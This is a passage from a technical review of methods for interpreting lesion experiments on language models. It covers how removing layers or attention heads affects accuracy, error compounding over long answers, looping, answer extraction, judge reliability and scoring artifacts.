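The two-rate model matters for a lesion study because it changes the meaning of $e$. A 200-token answer with 18 key tokens and a 1% error rate at each keeps 83% of its accuracy, almost the same as one with a 0.1% error rate at every token. The drop alone therefore doesn't show whether the lesioned model makes errors anywhere in the text or only when it has to produce a number. In the second case, the lesion has probably damaged the model's arithmetic. A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), argues that serious failures within one area of use fall into a limited number of recurring kinds. If this also holds for damaged models, reading a few dozen failed answers should reveal most of the kinds.

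Models also correct themselves. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) inserted a sentence claiming a different answer at 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the correct one. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when they made it answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when they let it continue, compared with 94.4% without the false hint.

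The fatal-error rate is thus $e = u(1-c)$, where $u$ is the rate of mistakes and $c$ is the share that the model later corrects. A lesion can change either $u$ or $c$. Suppose a model makes one mistake per 100 tokens and corrects 90% of them, so that $e = 0.001$. If a lesion reduces the share corrected to 50% without changing the rate of mistakes, $e$ rises to 0.005, and the probability that a 200-token answer contains no fatal error drops from 0.82 to 0.37.

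Uncorrected errors can cause further ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that mapped common words to whole numbers. Each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they compared, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

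To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's previous answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record had no errors, so context length alone did some harm. Larger models were less affected by length but were still affected by their own errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason before each answer, were not affected by their errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

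In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) concludes from theory that accumulated error has an upper bound when output tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, as in code, and a lower bound when they depend on many distant tokens, as in free-form writing. An error rate calculated from one kind of answer may therefore not apply to another, even for the same lesion.

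### One to three layers removed from reasoning models

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied lesions with much longer answers in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. They removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and one or two from s1.1-7B, another reasoning model. They also varied the thinking budget, the number of tokens the model may spend on its chain of thought, from 512 to 8,192. They used three removal methods. ShortGPT deletes the layers that change their input least, reverse-order pruning deletes the deepest layers except the last, and LaCo merges neighbouring layers. The tests were MATH-500, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition. A language model judged the answers so that correct ones in an unexpected format would still count.

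Qwen3-8B still benefited from longer thinking with one layer removed, but with two or three removed, its accuracy dropped sharply and extra thinking hardly helped. The smaller s1.1-7B lost much of the benefit after one removal, and after two its accuracy stayed flat or declined as the thinking budget grew. In the paper's opening comparison, however, which used an evaluation program's default settings, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24 collapsed after a single layer was removed.

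A table from their experiments on sampling temperature gives Qwen3-8B's AIME24 accuracy, averaged over the three removal methods. The figures here are for a temperature of 1, and the last row is the second row divided by the first.

| Thinking budget | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer removed (%) | 35.2 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Two layers removed (%) | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
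| Ratio | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss from the second missing layer is already there at the smallest budget, and the ratio then rises a little as the budget grows. If a constant error rate caused the loss, the ratio should shrink instead, and a ratio of 0.22 after 512 tokens would be practically zero after 8,192. The figures are noisy, since other runs with apparently the same settings differ by several points. The budget also limits only the thinking, and a model can write further working in its final answer, so total lengths may vary less than the budgets suggest. Even so, the results don't resemble exponential decay, and the damaged model's main problem was that it gained little from longer thinking.

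One reason is looping, which Wang and colleagues defined as an output containing the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. Removing one layer from s1.1-7B raised the share of looping outputs from 0.30 to between 0.77 and 0.97, depending on the method. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 0.10 to 0.40 with ShortGPT and to 0.53 with reverse-order pruning. When ShortGPT removed two layers, every output looped. In one example, a model correctly identified the prime number 17 and then kept repeating a sentence about what it divides. A larger budget doesn't help a model stuck in a loop like this, and neither does a judge that can read any format, because the model never writes an answer.

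Loops don't explain every drop in accuracy, though. Merging layers twice with LaCo left Qwen3-8B's loop fraction at 0.10, the same as in the intact model. After a small amount of fine-tuning, the merged model still solved at most 5 of the 30 AIME24 problems.

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the damaged models by training all their weights on up to 10,000 worked solutions. The loops almost disappeared, and models without two or three layers improved considerably. They still scored well below the intact model, and the gap widened as the budget grew. On the problem with the prime number 17, the repaired s1.1-7B wrote a fluent solution but settled on 11 as the prime and answered 5 instead of 110. Since the repaired model could finish its answers and was still wrong, broken output wasn't the only cause of the drop. But the training may have done some harm itself. In the lighter fine-tuning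 of Qwen3-8B with one layer deleted by ShortGPT, raising the learning rate lowered AIME24 accuracy from 43% to as little as 13%.

Changing how the program picked tokens didn't help either. A strong penalty on repeated tokens cut the one-layer model's AIME24 accuracy at the largest budget from 47.8% to 12.2%. Wang and colleagues take such failures as a sign of deeper damage. This inference is weak because mathematical working has to repeat numbers and symbols, and they don't report the intact model's results under the same penalty.

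In a final experiment, they removed each layer in turn and found that almost every one mattered for AIME24. They conclude that reasoning depends on the whole network. But errors compounding over long answers would produce the same result even if most layers had a very minor role. If removing a layer causes one extra fatal error per 10,000 tokens, accuracy falls by more than half on 8,000-token answers but by 2% on 200-token answers. Removing layers one at a time and scoring long answers is therefore a good way to detect that a layer does something, but a poor way to tell which layers matter most.

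### Why longer answers are more often wrong

A model's longer answers are usually less accurate, but harder problems also lead to longer chains, so this pattern would appear even if errors did not compound across tokens. Sorting answers by length and comparing their accuracy therefore can't show whether errors compound.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects. At regular intervals they copied an unfinished chain, forced an answer from the copy, and let the original continue. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the answer forced after $T$ tokens is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $\tau$ be the length at which the chain ends. The accuracy of the chains still running at $T$ is $M(T) = \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]$. For a later point $T'$,

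$$M(T') - M(T) = \mathbb{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] + \Big(\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]\Big)$$

The first term on the right measures how accuracy changes from $T$ to $T'$ for the same chains. The terms in brackets measure the effect of some chains finishing and leaving the group. Suppose three of four chains have the correct answer and two of those three finish. The group's accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

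Zhou and colleagues applied this to two intact reasoning models on MATH-500. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Continued thinking raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but the chains that finished early were disproportionately correct, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, continued thinking added 20.0 points and the loss of finished chains subtracted 24.4. The loss of finished chains also explained every decline in accuracy in the other models they tested.

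Sorting answers by length after they were generated was also misleading, because the longest groups consisted largely of answers that had hit the token limit. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points per 512 tokens across all answers, but by only 2.4 points among those that had ended on their own.

All these models were intact, but a lesioned model may really lose correct answers as it writes. To show this, an experimenter has to follow the same chains over time. Comparing the intact and lesioned models' curves isn't enough, because the lesion also changes which problems finish early.

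### Recording length and varying the budget

The first control, which takes almost no work, is to record the number of tokens in every answer from both models and whether the model stopped by itself or hit the token limit. Truncation alone can cause a large drop in score. Suppose 80% of a model's finished answers are correct and truncated answers are marked wrong. If 5% of its answers hit the limit, it scores 76%. If a lesion makes the model wordier, so that 40% hit the limit, the score falls to 48% even if the finished answers are as accurate as before.

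Intact models can differ in answer length by about that much. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave 53 models simple tasks such as sorting and addition. Phi-4 wrote 379 tokens per answer on average, while the related Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 6,781. They also report that a limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the accuracy of intact reasoning models from 72% to 44%.

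The compounding estimate is also more accurate when it averages $(1-e)^L$ over the recorded lengths of the individual answers. If half the answers have 100 tokens and half have 1,900, an error rate of 0.001 per token leaves 53% of the accuracy, but using the mean length of 1,000 would give 37%. If the lesioned model loops, the lengths should come from the intact model's answers, because the length of looping text doesn't reflect how much writing the problem required.

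Next, the experimenter varies the token limit, as Wang and colleagues did with lesioned models. If the damaged model catches up with the intact one as the limit rises, it was running out of tokens. If its score stays flat while the intact model's rises, it is probably looping or unable to use the extra tokens. A real decline with length would fit compounding, provided the same problems are compared at every limit. The largest limit should be high enough that the intact model almost never reaches it. *CRISP* used 30,000 tokens for this reason. When Zhou and colleagues raised their limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the share of truncated chains fell from 44% to 11%.

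### Short and long versions of the same items

A more direct test compares short and long answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for intact models by comparing arithmetic scores at different target lengths. For lesioned models, this test is still a proposal. Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with written and multiple-choice answers, but they varied the format and kept every answer short.

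The obvious way to test the effect of answer length is to ask the model for "only the number" in one condition and for full working in the other. Writing out the working also makes a problem easier, so the two conditions differ in difficulty as well as length. Comparing each lesioned score with the intact score in the same condition helps, but doesn't fully solve this.

The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues avoids the problem because every turn asks for the same operation. If the lesioned model keeps a share $r$ of the intact model's accuracy on one turn and errors are independent, it should keep $r^n$ over $n$ turns. With $r = 0.99$, it should keep 82% after 20 turns. A lower result suggests that earlier errors cause later ones or that the lesion has damaged the handling of long contexts. If $r$ is already 0.5 on the first turn, the lesion has damaged the lookup, the addition or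 the ability to reply in the expected form, and length isn't needed to explain the drop.

### Measuring the loss at each position

Teacher forcing shows how much harm the lesion does at each point in a text. The experimenter runs both models over the same correct solution $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ and calculates, for each token,

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{intact}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{lesion}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

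where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ the solution up to that token. If $d_t$ stays low and level while free generation collapses, the collapse probably comes from errors that accumulate in the model's own text. If $d_t$ rises towards the end, the lesion makes long contexts harder to use even when they contain no errors. High values at the numbers and low values elsewhere point to damaged arithmetic.

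This comparison is also a proposed design for lesioned models. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) made a similar comparison with intact GPT-2 models. It multiplied the average error per token by sentence length and checked whether the observed error was larger.

The average of $d_t$ can hide a lesion's effect on task performance. According to work cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, a model's loss on the roughly 9% of tokens that depend on distant context correlated strongly with its task performance, while its loss on the rest had almost no relation to it. A lesion that ruins only the model's predictions of the distant-context tokens could therefore leave the average nearly unchanged. The $d_t$ values also can't be converted into accuracy, because the model could have written many other correct solutions.

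### Exchanging chains between the models

In the last control, also a proposed design, the intact model writes the first half of a chain of thought and the lesioned model continues it. The models then swap roles. This design has precedents in work by Sinha and colleagues, who edited the records given to a model so that they contained a chosen share of errors, and by Zhou and colleagues, who cut chains at fixed points and sampled new continuations.

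If errors are independent and equally likely throughout the answer, each half contributes a factor of $(1-e)^{L/2}$ under the compounding formula. Accuracy then shouldn't depend on which half the lesioned model writes, and both mixed pairs should score the geometric mean of the two unmixed ones. The table compares this case with two others, using invented accuracies.

| First half | Second half | Constant error rate (%) | Harm mostly in the first half (%) | Harm mostly in the second half (%) |
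|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Intact | Lesioned | 57 | 74 | 45 |
| Lesioned | Intact | 57 | 45 | 74 |
| Lesioned | Lesioned | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the fourth column, the lesioned model can complete a good solution but starts badly, perhaps because it sets up the problem wrongly, and the intact model can't reach the right answer from that start. In the last column, the first half of the lesioned model's solution is sound and the failure comes later, perhaps because the model starts looping or never states its answer. Someone still has to read the chains to identify the mistake in either case.

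Several cuts are better than one, and all of them should come before the result first appears. If the first half already contains the result, the second model only has to copy it, and the tokens of the answer become almost certain. The intact model also needs a length limit. Without one, it can ignore the damaged text and solve the problem from the beginning, which would make the lesioned model's first half look better than it was. Even with a limit, it may correct errors that the lesioned model would have left alone, as Zhou and colleagues' false hints showed.

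Both unmixed pairs should go through the same cut and restart, so that all four pairs include any effect of interrupting the text. The random-lesion controls need the same treatment.

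## Separating unreadable answers from wrong answers

A lesioned model can lose credit in at least five ways without writing a wrong solution. For each way, the table shows an invented output for the egg question from the first section, whose answer is 19, and the result of applying two extraction rules. The strict rule takes the first number after "The answer is", and the permissive rule takes the last number anywhere in the text.

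| Failure | Output | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final-answer phrase | "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19 eggs." | nothing | 19 (right) |
| Wrong container | "The answer is nineteen." | nothing | nothing |
| Continuing past the answer | "The answer is 19. Q: A box holds 8 pens." | 19 (right) | 8 (wrong) |
| Looping | "4 × 6 = 24. 4 × 6 = 24. 4 × 6 = 24." | nothing | 24 (wrong) |
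| Ignoring the instruction | "Eggs keep for 3 weeks in the fridge." | nothing | 3 (wrong) |

The first three outputs contain the solution. The looping output contains half of it, and the last one gives no information about the model's arithmetic. Both rules find one correct answer in five, for a measured accuracy of 20%. But the readable-answer rate is 20% under the strict rule and 80% under the permissive one. The lower rate suggests that the model can't present its answers, while the higher one suggests that it can't calculate. A readable-answer rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which extraction rule produced it.

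When a model continues past its answer, the problem is easy to miss because the scoring program still finds a number. The risk is greatest when the prompt contains worked examples, since the model may then continue by writing another question. Cutting each output at the next "Q:" removes most of these cases.

### What models wrote with attention heads disabled

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, lesioned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and tested it on 32 short word problems from the SVAMP dataset. Each prompt began with a worked example that ended in "The answer is" and a number. For each problem, they chose which attention heads to disable by activation patching, which means copying a head's output from one run of the model into another. They copied outputs from a run with the worked example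 into a run whose example gave only the answer, and looked for the heads that brought the second run's next-token probabilities closest to the first's. They then set the outputs of these heads, about 12 per problem, to zero while the model wrote.

They also tested the lesions on prompts that asked for the answer without intermediate steps and on bare equations such as "28.0 − 15.0 =". As one control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. As another, they repeated the selection with random numbers in place of real head outputs, which tends to pick heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The table converts their percentages to correct answers out of 32.

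| Heads disabled | With working | Answer only | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected heads | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Random heads | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Heads selected with random numbers | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The zero in the first column could come from unreadable answers, wrong answers or both. Dura and colleagues print seven outputs from models without the selected heads, three of which show working. In one, the model had to work out how many 4-square-foot tiles would cover a 2-by-12-foot room. It repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached "The answer is". In another, it mixed the number 24 and the six friends from the worked example into a question about nails, then began to restate the question. In the third, about a Ferris wheel, it wrote that 18 − 10 = 5 and finished with "The answer is 2" instead of 120. The first two are unreadable, and the third is readable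 but wrong. The paper doesn't count how many outputs were of each kind, so these three chosen examples are the only evidence of how the score reached zero.

In the tile example, the model hadn't yet divided 24 by 4, and an answer forced at that point might well have been 24 instead of 6. So even this example isn't clearly a case where the model solved the problem and left out only the final phrase.

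The other two columns give better evidence of what the lesion damaged. In the answer-only condition, the prompt ended with "The answer is", so the model couldn't omit the phrase. Removing the selected heads then did hardly more harm than removing random ones, leaving four correct answers compared with five. Most of the extra harm from removing the selected heads appeared when the model had to write several sentences, which is consistent with damage to either writing or multi-step reasoning. On the bare equations, accuracy fell from 11 to 3 without the selected heads but stayed at 11 without random ones, which suggests a loss that has little to do with long answers. In the two examples, the damaged model copied 28.0 from the equation instead of subtracting, and gave 4 × 7 as 1980 followed by a long string of zeros. With 32 problems, though, a difference of one or two answers means nothing,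 and removing the heads selected with random numbers also did a good deal of damage in every column.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, disabled heads for a different purpose, to produce poor answers that they could train a model to avoid. They targeted retrieval heads, which copy words from earlier in the text into the answer. They found these heads by hiding a sentence in a long irrelevant passage and recording which heads attended to it while the model repeated it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they disabled 40 retrieval heads and, for comparison, 40 other heads.

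They report that the damaged model tended to lose track of something it had to keep consistent, and they give one example each of a name, a format and a line of reasoning. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the model shortened the name to "Chengdu", the name of the city, and left out part of the address. Ma and Okazaki saw names get lost only when retrieval heads were missing.

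The format example is less specific to retrieval heads, because removing 40 other heads also broke the format. The prompt asked for a rating of a story as JSON with a single "score" field. The intact model followed the format and gave 20. Without retrieval heads, the model made up other fields and gave 90. Without the 40 other heads, it answered in a sentence but still gave 20. A scorer that accepts only the requested format would fail both damaged models, although only the one without retrieval heads gave a different rating.

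In the reasoning example, a multiple-choice question about network routing tables, the model without retrieval heads chose D, then wrote that the correct answer wasn't listed, and finally settled on a reworded B. A program that takes the first letter would record D, and one that takes the last would record B. The correct option is A, which the intact model also missed, so this example shows confusion but no loss of a correct answer.

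Ma and Okazaki also varied the number of retrieval heads they disabled in Llama. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems declined noticeably with 30 to 50 heads disabled and dropped below 10% with more than 60. They settled on 40 because larger lesions produced incoherent repetition, which would have been useless for training. Lesion experiments would also benefit from keeping the lesion small enough for the model to write coherently, since its wrong answers are then more informative.

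### Losing the instruction and keeping the skill

A model that ignores the instruction may have lost the ability to follow it but kept the skill being tested. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this kind of damage in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used six simple tasks, such as making a noun plural or naming a country's capital, and presented each in two forms. One form gave ten examples from which the model had to infer the task (in-context learning), and the other gave a written instruction and one example.

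They multiplied the output of every attention head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the gates while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training rewarded good predictions in one form of the tasks and bad predictions in the other. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, so the gates couldn't have learned to suppress that task's answers.

On the plurals task, gates fitted to attention heads to suppress instruction following cut accuracy from 98% to 0% when the prompt gave an instruction, but only to 92% when it gave ten examples. A test that used only instructions would have suggested that these heads make plurals. Gates fitted to suppress the use of examples cut accuracy with ten examples from 98% to 0%, but also cut accuracy with an instruction to 21%. Across the six tasks, the model still performed well with instructions on three when the gates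 suppressed the use of examples, and with examples on four when they suppressed instruction following. Nam and colleagues conclude that the two abilities may use separable sets of heads, with some overlap that depends on the task.

The training searched for gates that would separate the two abilities, so the result shows only that this separation is possible. An ordinary lesion, aimed at some other function, may damage both abilities or neither. Still, the result is a reason to test a lesioned model with both kinds of prompt before concluding that it has lost a skill.

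### Dividing a drop between readability and correctness

If the scorer gives no credit for unreadable answers, accuracy is the product of two measurable quantities:

$$A = r\,q$$

Here $r$ is the readable-answer rate and $q$ is the accuracy among readable answers. Suppose an intact model has $r_0 = 0.98$ and $q_0 = 0.816$, which gives an accuracy of 0.80. A lesioned model has $r_1 = 0.60$ and $q_1 = 0.70$, which gives an accuracy of 0.42, a drop of 38 percentage points.

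The share of the fall that belongs to each factor depends on which one changes first. If readability falls first, it costs 0.38 × 0.816, or 31 points, and the fall in correctness costs the remaining 7. If correctness falls first, it costs 0.98 × 0.116, or 11 points, and readability costs 27. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the usual solution is to average them:

$$A_0 - A_1 = (r_0 - r_1)\,\frac{q_0 + q_1}{2} + (q_0 - q_1)\,\frac{r_0 + r_1}{2}$$

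The first term is 0.38 × 0.758 = 0.29 and the second is 0.116 × 0.79 = 0.09. About 29 of the 38 lost points therefore come from unreadable answers and 9 from wrong ones.

This split describes the scores but doesn't measure how much ability the model has lost. The unreadable 40% of answers might have come from the hardest questions, where long working gives a model more chances to start looping. In that case the readable answers come from easier questions, and 0.70 overstates the lesioned model's ability. The score can also understate its ability if the model gives short wrong answers that are readable and produces unreadable text only when it attempts a full solution.

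Without further evidence, the accuracy $A^*$ that the model would have reached with every output readable has only these limits:

$$r_1 q_1 \;\le\; A^* \;\le\; r_1 q_1 + (1 - r_1)$$

$A^*$ is 0.42 if all the unreadable answers were wrong and 0.82 if they were all right. The upper limit is higher than the intact model's 0.80, so the lesion might not have harmed the ability at all.

The intact model's results on the same questions can narrow this range. Suppose it gets 90% right where the lesioned model's answer was readable and 65% right where it wasn't, for its overall 80%. On the questions with readable answers, the lesion then lowered accuracy from 90% to 70%, a drop of 20 points. Comparing $q_0$ with $q_1$ suggested a drop of less than 12 points because the readable answers came from easier questions, so the 9 points assigned to correctness were too few.

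The upper limit also falls if the lesion never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The lesioned model could then have solved at most 65% of the questions with unreadable answers, so $A^*$ could be at most 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.68. That is 12 points below the intact model, so the lesion would have removed at least some ability. The assumption is only approximately true, because lesions occasionally correct an answer. For example, Mistral's score on WinoGrande rose slightly when it lost eight attention components.

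### Recovering answers from damaged text

A permissive extractor, such as the rule that takes the last number, is the simplest way to recover missing answers, but it can give credit by accident. The model that looped on the tile problem kept writing 24, and if the question had asked for the room's area, the extractor would have marked it right. To estimate how often this happens, the experimenter can score each output against the answer to a different question. Any matches are accidental, and the comparison is biased if they are more common for the lesioned model than for the intact one.

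A model used as a judge can recognise an answer spelled out as "nineteen" or given in the middle of a paragraph. Wang and colleagues used one for this reason. But a capable judge may complete a half-finished solution itself, especially if its prompt includes the correct answer, and then credit the damaged model with the result. It is safer to withhold the correct answer and have the judge either copy the final answer word for word or reply that there is none. A program can then check that the copied words occur in the output, and mark the answer.

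Judges may also misread broken text. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with two human experts at sorting answers by type of language impairment. The answers came from models that the researchers had disturbed by adding a vector to the residual stream. The judge agreed with at least one expert on 55% of the answers, while the experts agreed with each other on 80%. Of the 77 answers that the experts considered scrambled machine output, the judge agreed with them on only 23, while a small classifier trained partly on examples of such output agreed on 51. Sorting impairments is a different task from finding a number, so these figures don't give the error rate of a judge that marks mathematics. They do suggest checking such a judge against human readers on the lesioned model's own outputs, because it may work well on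 ordinary text but not on these.

To force an answer, the experimenter stops the model's output and appends "The answer is", so that the model has to give one. Constrained decoding has a similar effect. With either method, a guess can be scored as correct. The intact model that Dura and colleagues tested got 10 of 32 problems right when the prompt went straight to "The answer is", and 21 when it could write out its working. A correct forced answer therefore doesn't prove that the working before it helped. To measure how much the working helps, the experimenter can also force an answer from the lesioned model before it writes any, and compare its accuracy with and without working.

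Forcing an answer can also underestimate the model's ability. When Zhou and colleagues misled a model with false hints, it usually corrected itself if it could go on writing, but forcing an immediate answer prevented this. If a model loops, the output should be cut before the loop starts, since the appended phrase may otherwise become part of the repetition. Forced answers nearly always look readable, so the readable-answer rate has to come from the original outputs.

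Worked examples in the prompt show the model the expected format without relying on an instruction. They should help a model that has lost instruction following but can still learn from examples, as in the experiment by Nam and colleagues. A single example also closed most of the gap in Swahili and Arabic for Wen and colleagues' damaged model. But the model may copy from the examples. With the selected heads disabled, one of Dura and colleagues' models answered 7.0, the answer to the example, when the correct answer was 20. In their Ferris wheel problem, the example and the question both had the answer 120, so copying would have earned a point. The intact model's working shows that it multiplied 8 by 15, but the final number alone would not have distinguished this from copying. Examples should therefore have different answers from the question, and it is worth counting how often the damaged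 model repeats the examples' answers.

### Detecting loops and scrambled text

Looping is easy to measure automatically. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the repetition rate is the share of n-grams in an output that have already occurred in it:

$$\mathrm{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

One damaged model in the study by He and colleagues wrote "and your" over and over. If each word is one token, 40 repetitions make 80 tokens and 77 four-token sequences, of which only two are distinct. The repetition rate $\mathrm{rep}_4$ is 1 − 2/77, or 0.97. Text with no repeated four-token sequence scores 0.

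The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a standard program such as gzip. These programs replace repeated passages with short references, so loops shrink much more than normal writing. The 40 repetitions of "and your" take up 360 characters and compress to about 20 bytes plus a small file header, while ordinary English of that length usually shrinks by less than half. The compression ratio doesn't require choosing $n$, and it also detects loops longer than a few words. However, it rises with text length even in normal writing, so the comparison should use passages of equal length.

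Neither measure has a natural threshold, because correct mathematical working also repeats numbers and phrases, and some intact models loop. One solution is to set the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of the intact model's correct answers on the same test. Recording where the repetition begins also helps, because an output that states its answer and then loops is still readable.

Both measures miss text that is broken but not repetitive. Another of the damaged models in He and colleagues' study produced a string of digits and stray symbols, which may contain few repeated sequences and compress poorly. Scoring the output with the intact model by teacher forcing can detect this, because the intact model will give most of those tokens a very low probability. It will give loops a high probability, since a repeated phrase soon becomes highly predictable, so this check complements the other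 two measures.

Decoding settings also affect these rates. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* used greedy decoding with no repetition penalty and found repetition loops in 43.4% of outputs. The paper acknowledges that greedy decoding can make loops more common. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used a repetition penalty because some of its models looped even without a lesion. The intact model's loop rate under the same settings is therefore an essential baseline.

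### Sorting outputs by type of impairment

Both of these studies classify more than loops, using categories from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* covers 112,426 outputs from five models of about one billion parameters, with lesions in either the attention or the feed-forward components. The prompts tested connected text production, comprehension of words and sentences, and repetition. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked each of 21 symptoms as present or absent, in semantic, syntactic, phonological, fluency and other categories.

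Several of the symptoms, such as repetition loops, correspond to ways of losing credit on a test. Going off topic, which affected 39.4% of the outputs, is close to ignoring the instruction. The meaning was unclear in 14.4%. Lesions to feed-forward components more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while lesions to attention more often produced problems such as false starts. The differences were reliable but small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The broad contrast held when a different model judged the outputs, but the results for individual symptoms changed, so a study that depends on one symptom needs its own check against human readers.

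*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses a classifier to sort each text into one of five classes. One is normal speech, and three are types of aphasia: Broca's (halting and ungrammatical), Wernicke's (fluent but making little sense) and a class that combines two milder types. The fifth, "model scrambles", covers loops, stray brackets and other output that no patient would produce. The classifier learned the four human classes from transcripts of people retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich, and the fifth from 259 outputs of lesioned models. It classified 83.3% of new transcripts correctly.

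The researchers used this classifier to search for attention heads whose removal would make a model sound aphasic without scrambling its output. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models, and the other 12 produced scrambled output. With 101 heads disabled, Llama-2-13B-chat reduced Cinderella to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", but still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story. That answer does not establish that the model knew the story but couldn't tell it, because a model that answers yes to everything would pass the same check. Also, when the intact model had answered yes, the study kept the lesioned model's story only if the lesioned model had answered yes too.

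Other tests showed wider damage. The lesioned models typically answered 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. On exam questions from two MMLU subjects, the log-probability of the correct answer typically fell by 0.89, which reduced its probability to about 41% of its previous value. The probabilities of the wrong options may have fallen as well, so this doesn't show that the models would have chosen different answers.

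Neither set of categories is enough by itself for a test of mathematics or knowledge, because a fluent answer with the wrong number has no symptoms. The labels are most useful for sorting unreadable answers, and they should be based on the test's own outputs. When the researchers gave new prompts to models with lesions chosen to imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, the writing was still impaired, but the classifier found the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers.

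## Using likelihood scoring and reading its results

Likelihood scoring never produces an unreadable answer, because the program always picks one of the supplied candidates, however badly the lesion has damaged the model's writing. But the result depends on several settings of the scoring program, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal their effect. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, measured this effect for quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers at lower precision. As in a lesion experiment, they compared one model's answers to the same questions before and after a change.

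Their clearest example is SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 questions from HaluEval, each with a correct answer and a made-up one. Under length-normalised continuation scoring, 4-bit quantization raised accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. Under the plain sum, the gain was 0.8 points, which was not significant. Under letter scoring, accuracy fell by 13.6 points with the options in their published order and by 7.3 points when averaged over both orders.

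Abbas and colleagues write the measured change as

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{instrument}}$$

where the last term is the change in the scoring method's own error. If the method makes the same errors before and after, it can make a real effect look smaller but can't create or reverse one. If the lesion changes those errors, for example by making the model prefer whichever option comes first, it can do both.

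### Letters or full answer texts

Letter scoring only works if the model can connect options to their labels. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, four of the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested did better with letters than with full texts, but three others scored at chance with letters. If the intact model is at chance, a lesion can't lower its score, so the experimenter should first check that the intact model scores well with the chosen method.

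Some models choose mostly by position. HaluEval's published order always puts the correct answer first, and SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order but 0.5% when Abbas and colleagues reversed it. Under continuation scoring, the model scored 47.6%, slightly below chance. A lesion that weakened its preference for the first option would look like a loss of knowledge in the published order and a gain in the reversed one. Compressing models with 4-bit quantization significantly changed how often all eight chose the first option, by up to 11 points across all tests combined.

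The usual remedy for a preference for one answer position is to rotate the options. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, did this for three-option questions about images. They scored each question three times, so that every option appeared once in each position, and averaged each option's log-probabilities. A fixed preference for one position then adds the same amount to every option's average and can't affect the choice.

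Rotating the answer options doesn't make letter scoring equivalent to continuation scoring. Abbas and colleagues measured accuracy changes with both methods across 64 comparisons and found a correlation of only 0.10 between them. If random noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation could have reached about 0.77. Rotating the options through all positions raised it only to 0.13, so the methods also differ in something other than position preference.

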